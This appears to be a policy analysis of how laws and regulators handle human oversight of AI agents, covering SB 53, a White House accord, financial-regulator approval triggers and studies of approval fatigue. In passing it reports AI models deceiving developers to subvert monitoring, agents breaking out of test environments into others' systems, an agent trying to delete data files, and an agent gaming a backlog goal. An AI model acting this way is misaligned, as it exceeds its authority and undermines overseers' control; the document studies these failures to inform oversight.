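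A large developer that does not follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a promise of human review for risky actions is enforceable once it is in the framework. As with the EU Code, the company can later weaken the promise. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need the state's approval.

Developers also have to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. These summaries could reveal that a model had evaded monitoring during tests. They would not describe how a hospital or security company supervises the agent it later builds around the model,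 and SB 53 places no duties on those organisations.

The duty to report on internal use is more unusual. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Some of the most autonomous agents work inside AI companies, on code and research that outsiders never see, and a law that applied only at release would not cover them. The public will not see the summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law.

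### Incidents on loss of control and deception

Developers must report four types of "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services:

| Incident | What harm or danger it requires |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or unauthorised changes or copying | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises | Harm resulting from it |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
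| A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed |

The statute does not define loss of control, unlike the EU Code, which ties it to people's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. A single injury is enough to make a loss of control reportable. But if a model escaped control and caused $900 million in damage without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control, and the damage would be too small to count as a catastrophe.

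Deception is the only type of incident that can be reportable before any harm has occurred, so it is the closest thing in SB 53 to an early warning. But the model must deceive its developer; an agent that falsifies the records its user relies on doesn't qualify. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count either, which is sensible because developers run such tests routinely and would otherwise have to report the deception they found. Deception during an ordinary coding test could still count if it showed a materially higher risk.

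A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If a model deceives its developer about an incident, neither period starts until the developer discovers it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

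Whether the developer of the security company's agent must report the attack depends on whether the agent had "meaningful" oversight, because nobody died or was injured, nobody tampered with the model's parameters, and the model did not deceive its developer. If 300 unread approvals counted as meaningful oversight, the developer would not have to tell California about the attack, even though it did more than $1 billion in damage. Otherwise, the developer would have 15 days to report it. A later section applies the same rules to a real event, the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

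### Why California chose disclosure

The veto is the simplest explanation. Governor Newsom had vetoed a bill, passed by the legislature, that would have let the state punish the release of a dangerous model, so its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had good reason to try something Newsom was more likely to sign. In June 2025, a report that Newsom had commissioned called for whistleblower protections and more transparency about how companies develop models, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 along those lines. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report's emphasis on transparency "perhaps gave the green light".

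Disclosure could also be defended on the merits. In a 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted a dilemma from the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio: rules based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared. Disclosure is a reasonable response to this dilemma because incident reports and risk assessments are the kind of evidence lawmakers would need for stricter rules later.

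Fixed rules can also become outdated quickly, as METR's fivefold change to its research threshold showed. SB 53 reduces this risk, perhaps deliberately, by leaving capability thresholds to the companies. It fixes some numbers, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, and requires the Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The department's list does not include "catastrophic risk", so no regular review will cover that definition's wording on oversight.

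### Objections from both sides

Opponents of regulation thought that even the evidence for catastrophic risk was too weak, and that early safeguards could hold back innovation. This objection was stronger against SB 1047 than against SB 53. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations opposed SB 1047. Under SB 53, a company that believes its models are harmless can keep selling them and say that they are harmless, if the statement is reasonable and made in good faith.

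The objection to separate state laws is more serious. CalMatters quotes a supporter of SB 53 who still thought that "frontier AI safety is best addressed at the federal level". California and New York now share a definition but have different deadlines, penalties and filing requirements, which adds paperwork with no obvious gain in safety. Cooley reports that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. SB 53 already addresses part of this problem by letting developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the Office of Emergency Services designates one.

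People who wanted SB 1047 can object that SB 53 lets a company describe a dangerous practice accurately and continue it. The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The law does not require an outside audit, so the state depends heavily on what companies and their employees tell it. SB 53 does protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger, and this may be one of its more useful provisions. New York removed its own version of this protection when it amended the RAISE Act.

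The case for disclosure is also weaker for human oversight than for capability thresholds. Nobody knows which test results will signal danger in two years, but lawmakers do not need to know that to require that somebody receives an alert when an agent enters another company's network, or has the authority to stop it. Deciding who should have this duty is harder. A developer cannot supervise its customers' agents, so the duty would have to fall partly on the organisations that use them, and SB 53 covers only developers.

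### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The US government has no statute equivalent to SB 53. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

One clause concerns autonomous action, though it doesn't use the term. It calls for companies to have internal controls that keep their models from hacking into technical systems or accessing them "in unintended ways" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this language to incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. Anthropic, for example, had reported four cases in which its Claude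 models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

This clause is broader than SB 53's definition in two ways. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and it applies whether or not a person was watching, so it would still cover an intrusion that someone had negligently approved. But it doesn't specify whose intentions matter. A criminal who tells a model to break into a bank's systems intends the access, while the model's developer presumably does not.

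The accord also adds an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. All three oversee the company, like the risk committees in the EU Code. None of these measures requires a person to approve or monitor a model's individual actions. The outside audit is still notable because SB 53 does not require one and New York dropped its own requirement.

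*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for completing an audit. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

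SB 53 could give some of these promises legal force. A large developer's framework must describe how it incorporates national standards and the industry's agreed best practices, and the accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to develop both. If a company writes the clause on hacking into its California framework, it will have to comply with that clause, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty if it does not.

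## Financial and consumer regulators: approval triggers and deployer responsibility

SB 53 places no duties on the organisations that deploy agents, but many of them already answer to a financial or consumer regulator. In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, advised banks and other firms to decide in advance when an agent must stop and ask a person. The same month, four UK regulators instead set out how existing law applies to agents. Under their approach, a firm can mostly choose how closely to watch its agent, but it has to answer for what the agent does.

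### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

In its final guidance, published on 15 October, the FSB advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and to oversee higher-risk uses more intensively, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB strengthened this advice after its June draft, partly because financial firms were showing more interest in agents.

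DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists 12 voluntary practices that firms can adapt to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risk. One is human supervision in proportion to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each application. The June draft, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), called the practices a "menu" and said they were not intended to establish an international standard. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not develop the draft practices to address the risks of frontier models, although some of the practices would help.

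A bank would still be unwise to ignore the practices. Skadden, another law firm, expects them to influence how national supervisors work (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). If a supervisor asks a bank what its triggers are, replying that the guidance is voluntary will be a poor answer. The industry association GFMA (2026) seems to have anticipated this influence, because it asked the FSB to keep the practices principles-based and said that neither they nor the case studies should become prescriptive rules.

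The FSB is concerned that agents could behave unpredictably, take unauthorised actions or disrupt the infrastructure they connect to. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that the June draft also warned of agents straying from a firm's intentions without anyone noticing. DIGIT describes a case study of a large life insurance company in which tests showed that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. An approval trigger for deletions would have referred that attempt to an employee, provided that software outside the model held the deletion until the employee answered.

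The June draft's examples of controls included human approval or dual authorisation above set thresholds, limits on access to payment systems, and audit trails, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. Dual authorisation resembles the two-person check in Article 14, except that it protects money rather than people identified by a camera. Certavixx Technologies, which replied to the consultation, said the draft's other controls for agents included lists of prohibited actions, an identifier for each agent, and kill switches.

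The FSB also dropped a recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". According to The Express Tribune, the final guidance warns that an agent's reasoning differs from a person's, and that it may pursue the goal a firm gives it in unexpected ways. This was a sensible change. A junior employee with a £5,000 spending limit usually understands what the limit is for, and will hesitate before doing something that stays within it but defeats its purpose. An agent may not hesitate, and it can repeat the same mistake thousands of times within hours.

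### How to set a trigger

Certavixx gives the example of one model in three jobs: drafting internal research summaries, recommending credit decisions to a human underwriter, and executing payments for a company's treasury. A mistake in the first job wastes some time, while a mistake in the third can send money to the wrong account. Certavixx therefore wants controls to depend on the authority a firm delegates, the potential harm, whether anyone can reverse it, what the agent connects to, and how fast an error would spread.

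To become a trigger, a criterion of this kind has to be a condition that software can check. An insurer whose agent handles claims might use conditions like these:

| Condition | Possible trigger | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A payout above £2,000, or a total above £5,000 to one customer in a month | A low limit produces many requests, and a high one lets large errors through |
| Reversibility | A rejection letter, a deletion or a payment to an outside account | The insurer can withdraw a letter, but the customer may already have acted on it |
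| Sensitivity of data | Sending medical records outside the company | The agent might copy a diagnosis into an ordinary email |
| Novelty | A payee, tool or type of claim that the agent has not dealt with before | Nearly everything is new in the first few weeks |

The monthly total in the first row is there to catch split payments.

A company can also set limits on agents that it does not run. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) advises businesses and public services to check who sent an agent and what its owner allowed it to do, and to get fresh confirmation from the owner before anything unusual or irreversible. A business may be unable to tell a customer from an agent working through the customer's own browser, so he wants spending caps and confirmations to apply to the action, whoever performs it. These checks also work against a hijacked agent, since they don't rely on the agent to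 respect its permissions.

Reversibility probably deserves more weight than size, because it also shows when waiting for approval is the wrong choice. If a bank's agent spots a suspicious transfer overnight, the money could be gone before anyone answers a request for approval. The bank can let the agent freeze the transfer immediately but require it to get a person's approval before closing the customer's account. A mistaken freeze inconveniences the customer, but an employee can release the transfer in the morning.

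For size, a firm can at least make a rough calculation. Approval is worth its cost when

p × c × L > k

where p is the chance that a payout is wrong, c is the chance that the reviewer notices, L is the loss if nobody does, and k is the cost of the check. Suppose the insurer's agent gets one payout in 1,000 wrong, reviewers catch half of the errors and each check costs £4. If the whole of a wrong payout is lost, approval makes sense for payouts above £8,000. The £2,000 limit in the table would then be too cautious.

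Triggers are easier to inspect than a general duty of effective oversight because a supervisor doesn't first have to decide what "effective" or "meaningful" oversight is. It can ask a bank for its list of triggers and search the payment records for anything above the limit that went through without approval. The search wouldn't show whether the person who approved a payment had read the request, but it would identify banks that ignore their own limits.

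### Setting limits before the agent's behaviour is known

To calculate the limit, the insurer must estimate p, the error rate, before the agent has handled many real claims. If the agent actually gets one payout in 100 wrong, the limit should be £800, and the insurer has been paying every claim between £800 and £8,000 without a check. The error rate can also change whenever a supplier replaces the model.

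Failing to anticipate a kind of action that needs approval is a worse mistake than setting a threshold at the wrong number. An insurer might tell its agent to reduce the backlog of claims, and the agent might start encouraging customers with complicated cases to withdraw them. This involves no payout, deletion, medical record or unfamiliar payee, so none of the triggers in the table would stop it. The agent would have interpreted its goal in an unexpected way, as the FSB warns, and the backlog figures would improve. Testing before release helps, as it did with the life insurer's agents, but testers mostly look for failures they can already imagine.

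A firm can reduce the problem by starting with low limits and raising them as evidence accumulates. According to the law firm Wiggin, UK regulators have similarly suggested that companies could release agents' capabilities in stages so that people can monitor them in real time. The insurer should also review a random sample of the payouts below its limit. Otherwise it can't find out if its estimate of p was wrong.

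But low limits produce more requests, and people who receive too many tend to stop reading them. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* argues that the limits of human review at scale shaped the June draft's recommendations on oversight. If AI does most of the checking, the trigger determines which few cases a person reviews. That is a reasonable use of people's time, but an insurer that relies on it needs to know how often the checking AI misses the same errors as the agent. This is likely to happen more often if both run on the same model.

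### The UK regulators' joint statement

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published its statement on 30 October 2026. The forum brings together four UK regulators: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator, Ofcom. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) describes the regulators' work on personal AI agents, which act for individual people, and how existing legal frameworks apply to them. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, summarises the message: the law still applies to agents, not least to the companies that offer them to consumers.

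A company therefore cannot excuse a breach by pointing to its agent's autonomy. If a travel company's AI booking agent tells customers that a ticket is refundable when it isn't, consumer law protects them just as it would if an employee or a fixed script had given them the same false information. The regulator does not have to establish whether a person was watching the agent.

The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. The ICO can impose a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches of data protection law.

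American regulators seem to have reached a similar position. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, writes that liability under US consumer protection law extends to what a company's autonomous agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not reach as far. Two years earlier Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected when the agency penalised the developer of a writing tool because its customers could use it to produce fake reviews. The two positions are compatible, since both make a company responsible for the agents it uses without making a developer automatically responsible for whatever its customers do.

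Relying on existing law has the advantage of covering the ordinary agents that Article 14 leaves out. A booking agent is not a high-risk system under the AI Act, and even for a recruitment agent, no oversight duty applies until December 2027. Consumer law already applies to the travel company, and it lets the company choose the cheapest precaution that works. Paying someone to read every conversation would be expensive, and the reviewer might still miss the error. The company could instead have its software insert the refund terms from the ticketing database, so that the agent never writes them. A rule requiring human review would have made the company pay for a reviewer even though the software change is the better solution.

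### Expectations before an agent is launched

The UK regulators support approval triggers as well as liability. In their March 2026 discussion paper, the DRCF's *The future of agentic AI*, they present regulation as something that should enable innovation. According to *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, they also want clear thresholds for when machines defer to people, especially where an outcome could alter someone's legal position. Humans must be genuinely involved in decisions with legal or similarly significant consequences, rather than rubber-stamping them. Other advice includes giving agents access to data only when they need it, keeping records that an auditor can use and telling consumers plainly when they are dealing with an agent.

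The FCA has gone further than its fellow signatories. In July, PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA was calling for tougher AI rules as banking agents spread. In late November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, and for technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy financial agents. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits and has described good and poor practice. These steps suggest that the FCA wants to shape what firms do in advance, not only punish them afterwards.

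The DRCF (2026) also released a joint letter to ministers on 16 November, setting out what the four regulators expect of firms bringing personal agents to market. Loosemore quotes its complaint that engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open". That is a problem when firms don't need approval in advance, because if a company launches before talking to the regulators, they may learn how its agent behaves at the same time as its customers do.

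Loosemore complains that the government has not published a position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf. He thinks the rules for these agents should not become a subset of the rules for shopping. He has a point, because somebody who loses a benefit after her agent fills in a form wrongly needs the decision corrected quickly, and fining the company that made the agent would not restore the benefit.

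### Where liability is weakest

Somebody has to show who was responsible for a harm before anyone pays compensation for it. According to Wiggin, the DRCF has acknowledged that autonomy and cascading errors may make this harder. Ashurst, another law firm, describes a problem of "many hands", in which the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer each hold part of the responsibility. The travel company might blame the firm that sold it the agent, and that firm might blame an update to the model.

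This will become more common as agents take on longer tasks. The DRCF's March paper ranks agents on five levels, from "tool" to "autonomous actor", and Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* notes that the top two levels were still largely theoretical at the time. That assessment seems to have become outdated quickly, since the UK's minister for AI told Parliament about incidents in which agents had worked largely unattended.

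The think tank interface argued in a 2025 policy brief that agents' unpredictability also makes it hard to prove that anyone could have prevented the harm. The brief proposed moving responsibility towards developers as agents become more autonomous and users lose control over them. Its model for this is the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from a car's occupant to the manufacturer or software developer once the car can drive itself to a certain standard.

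This seems to conflict with holding the deployer fully responsible, but how far depends on who the deployer is. Unlike a passenger, who cannot change what a car is able to do, a bank chooses its agent's tools, permissions and triggers, so it should not escape responsibility by giving the agent more freedom. A bank that has compensated its customers could still try to recover the money from its supplier, if the contract allows it. Someone who uses a personal agent to renew her insurance is much more like a passenger, since she has little idea how the agent works and cannot test it. In her case, making the company behind the agent responsible is fairer and more likely to improve the agent.

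Liability also affects how the insurer sets its limit. Without it, the insurer would count only its own losses in L and ignore the harm to a customer who goes without treatment because the agent wrongly rejected her claim. If the insurer has to compensate her, L rises for rejections, and the insurer has a financial reason to require approval for more of them.

That incentive stops growing once the harm exceeds what a company can pay. A firm with £50 million in assets whose agent causes £2 billion in damage will lose at most £50 million, so its owners have no financial reason to spend more on preventing that damage than on preventing £50 million in damage. Fines don't help, because a bankrupt company can't pay those either. If the agent kills people, money does not compensate them at all. The FSB's triggers would apply before such harm occurred, but they are voluntary, concern only financial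 firms and were not written with frontier models in mind.

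## The proposal not to build fully autonomous agents, and the evidence on human overseers

Four researchers at Hugging Face have proposed that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, a more direct rule than fines or liability. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit to offset them. They prefer agents that stay partly under human control. This depends on people supervising agents well, and most of the evidence on whether they can is discouraging.

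### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues grade agents by how much the model decides about what a program does:

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the course of the program | Everything |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool to run and with what inputs | What functions the program performs |
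| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code | Nothing |

They collected claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, sorted them under 14 values and judged how greater autonomy affects each value. They found that benefits can grow along with the risks for five of the values, including efficiency and assistance to users, but that only the risks grow for privacy, safety and security.

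One reason is that steps that are safe individually can combine into something harmful. Another is that an agent operating a computer as a person would can delete files or spend money from a saved card without setting off a warning. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. A fifth-level agent, which writes and runs its own code, could get around that block in a way no developer foresaw, so Mitchell and colleagues propose not building agents at that level.

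The paper's main historical example is from 1980, when warning computers falsely reported over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. The episode is a strong argument for having people check a warning before they do something irreversible. It gives less support to a rule about agents that write code, because a false alarm alone was enough to create the danger.

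Mitchell and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents" but many foreseeable harms. They oppose full autonomy even for artificial general intelligence, the very capable and versatile AI that several companies aim to build, because they think people should always keep some control.

### Whether rising risk justifies a ban

Rising risk cannot justify a ban by itself. By the same ratings, risk also rises between the third and fourth levels, yet Mitchell and colleagues do not propose to ban multi-step agents. A further step in autonomy is worth taking if

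ΔB > ΔR

where ΔB is the extra benefit and ΔR is the extra expected harm. The ratings indicate that ΔR is positive but not how large it is. The case for stopping before the fifth level therefore depends on ΔB being close to zero there, or on ΔR jumping because nobody can halt an agent that overrides its controls.

The claim about benefits looks weak, because the paper itself finds that more autonomy can make agents more useful, and programming agents now routinely write and run new code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a setting in which software, rather than the user, checks each action of the company's programming agent. Business customers who used this setting submitted about 25% more code changes than those who didn't. The setting may not have caused the whole difference, since more productive teams may have been more likely to choose it. But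 Nuro, a self-driving technology company, leaves research agents running overnight, presumably because it benefits from doing so.

The claim about a jump in risk is stronger, but it depends on what counts as full autonomy. In their table, Mitchell and colleagues classify any agent that creates and executes new code as fully autonomous. Banning such agents would remove most programming agents, and programming accounts for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sees from its business customers. In their introduction, however, they use a narrower description: agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that description, the ban would cover only agents without effective outer limits and would allow an agent that writes code on a sealed computer with no network connection.

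The narrower ban is much easier to defend, but a developer can't always tell in advance whether it applies. An agent may stay within its limits for months and then find a gap in them. In practice, the rule would become a duty to show that the limits hold, and Mitchell and colleagues call for new methods of verifying that agents cannot override human constraints. That duty would require more of developers than any oversight rule in force, but they could keep the benefits of an agent whose limits they could show to hold.

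Users also help set an agent's autonomy. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A company could obey a ban by selling only agents that ask for permission, but many of its customers would turn the requests off.

Baum and colleagues accept that people will not watch each step, so they propose the lesser safeguard of setting rules and escalation conditions before the agent starts. They build on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automated machinery, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, because attention drifts and supervisors get used to anomalies. Baum and colleagues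 therefore move most of the effort to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

Baum and colleagues also identify where this can fail. The owner of the Secretary Agent might forget to write a rule about unpublished results, the agent's setup might not convey the rule, the agent might break it, or the owner might miss the breach when she reads the logs. A manager can ask a human assistant whether he sees why confidentiality matters and correct him if he doesn't. They doubt that such a conversation reliably changes what an AI agent will do. Their account is philosophical and includes no trial of the method, but people can at least do what the method requires at their own pace.

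### How agents weaken the people who supervise them

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that the way companies now design and deploy agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. Two of its authors had earlier opposed full autonomy and recommended the human control that this paper criticizes.

The quickest effect is approval fatigue. When an agent asks for permission at every step, its user gets used to approving and, after enough harmless requests, stops reading them. To check the requests properly, she would have to follow the agent's plan, choice of tools, stated reasoning and output, all of which appear faster than she can review them.

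An agent's overseer also has two conflicting jobs, supervising the agent and getting her own work done. Pilots and plant operators supervise automation as their profession, but an agent's overseer is usually the person who wanted the task done. If she needs working code by five o'clock, every refusal delays her, and nobody else is checking whether the actions she approves are safe. A law can require an employer to appoint an overseer, but that person may still be the one who gains most from approving the agent's actions.

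Loss of skill takes longer, and Feng and colleagues list it among the gradual harms of autonomy, as opposed to immediate ones such as leaks of private information. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the problem an irony of automation, because operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are less prepared to take over when a machine fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

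They summarise their case as "oversight degrades the overseer", which treats fatigue and loss of skill as if they had the same cause. Overseeing causes fatigue, or at least it does when the requests are badly designed. Skill fades mainly because people stop doing the underlying work, and it would fade just as fast if nobody asked them to oversee anything. Cutting the number of requests would therefore reduce fatigue but wouldn't slow the loss of skill.

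The evidence for skill loss is also more limited. It comes largely from older automation, programmers' own reports and early studies of chatbots, such as one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of this research followed people supervising agents for a year to see whether they got worse at it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add a more speculative worry about training. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next users less careful. An agent might also learn which failures its users tend to miss. The paper does not show that this has happened.

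Their remedies fall into six groups, and most of them require something of the employer as well as the developer:

| Group | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The user records her own decision before she sees the agent's | Anchoring on the agent's suggestion |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and submits all the changes together | Fatigue from many small requests |
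| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants known errors in the agent's output and counts how many the reviewer catches | Attention that fades without anyone noticing |
| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the task without AI | Loss of skill |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks, and shifts for long tasks | Fatigue |
| Role design | The person who approves an action does not benefit from it | The conflict between using and overseeing |

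These proposals are sensible, but they come from a position paper and nobody has tested them together on agents. Some have obvious drawbacks. Separating the user from the overseer means paying a second person, and someone who runs an agent on her private email has nobody else to ask. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and the paper acknowledges that an employer could reuse it to judge performance. Reviewers who know about the planted errors may also learn to look for those and little else.

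Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue against the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They say that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts while the user is still trying to follow it, and that agents are changing faster than anyone can study their users. The comparison does seem poor, but measuring how well people supervise agents would be a better way to find out whether they adapt.

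### Experiments on overseers

Research on how people oversee automated systems is much older than AI agents. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed these studies and distinguished two related failures. Complacency means monitoring a machine too little, which occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

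Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. These findings are a problem for Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies partly on overseers being aware of the bias. Automation bias also affects teams, so a second reviewer may add less protection than expected. The typical user of an agent works under the conditions that produce complacency, because people delegate tasks to get on with something else.

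Evidence from government supports the same conclusion, though overseers there err both by trusting algorithms too much and by overriding them badly. Ben Green of the University of Michigan collected much of this evidence in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently detained defendants whose risk scores favoured release, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A high rate of overrides therefore does not prove that oversight is good.

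Explaining the algorithm's reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. However, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect. People also sometimes do better if they have to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's.

All of these people were judging a single score or match. The most direct evidence on agents comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Each worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or refused its requests. At some point the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. They then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, the software that checks actions in place of the user. The published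 totals imply these results:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the software stopped 89%. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 89.6%, only six more commands out of 1,053 than the software alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

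Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and users who do may read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers, they would miss more than half.

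The insurer set its £8,000 limit for deciding which payouts need approval by assuming that reviewers catch half of the errors. If they catch 13.6%, the limit should be about £29,400, and if they catch 5%, it should be £80,000. Insurance clerks may do much better than programmers, but a firm that has never measured its reviewers doesn't know which limit is right.

### What one company's usage data can show

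Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most commands are harmless, so even attentive users would approve nearly all of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. People seem to engage more when a request describes a decision they understand and care about, although many of those rejections probably concern taste rather than danger.

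In its February 2026 study, Anthropic took experienced users' more frequent interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. But people who interrupt to get better code may not be checking whether the agent is safe. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic also lists users wanting to take the next step themselves, having had enough help, and changing the requirements. None of the listed reasons is about preventing harm, though the list is not exhaustive.

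Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is at best suggestive evidence against the claim that risk rises as people give up control, because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own settings, so some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The experiment is much better evidence because the person and the software judged identical commands.

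Data from one company can show what a very large number of people did, rather than what they say they do, and no university could easily collect it. But these users mostly write software, which they can test in ways that a recruiter cannot test a rejection letter. Anthropic often cannot see whether a customer's employees review an agent's work later, and it has no data on competitors' agents. Its future figures will also not be easy to compare with the old ones, because automatic approval is now the default for most individual and team users.

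Anthropic also decides what to publish, though it has reduced that problem somewhat by letting groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR analyse roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic says it could review their work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse its models. A regulator that wants to know how people supervise agents in hospitals or banks will still need data from those institutions.

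### Making organisations prove that oversight works

Lawmakers have mostly required oversight without asking for any such evidence. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by having somebody click a button. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. None requires an agency to test, before adopting an algorithm, whether its staff can oversee it.

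Green's larger complaint is that these rules can do harm by making a bad algorithm look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It then upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it can change sentences, and then it needs to be good. Oversight rules also shift blame to the people overseeing the algorithm. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

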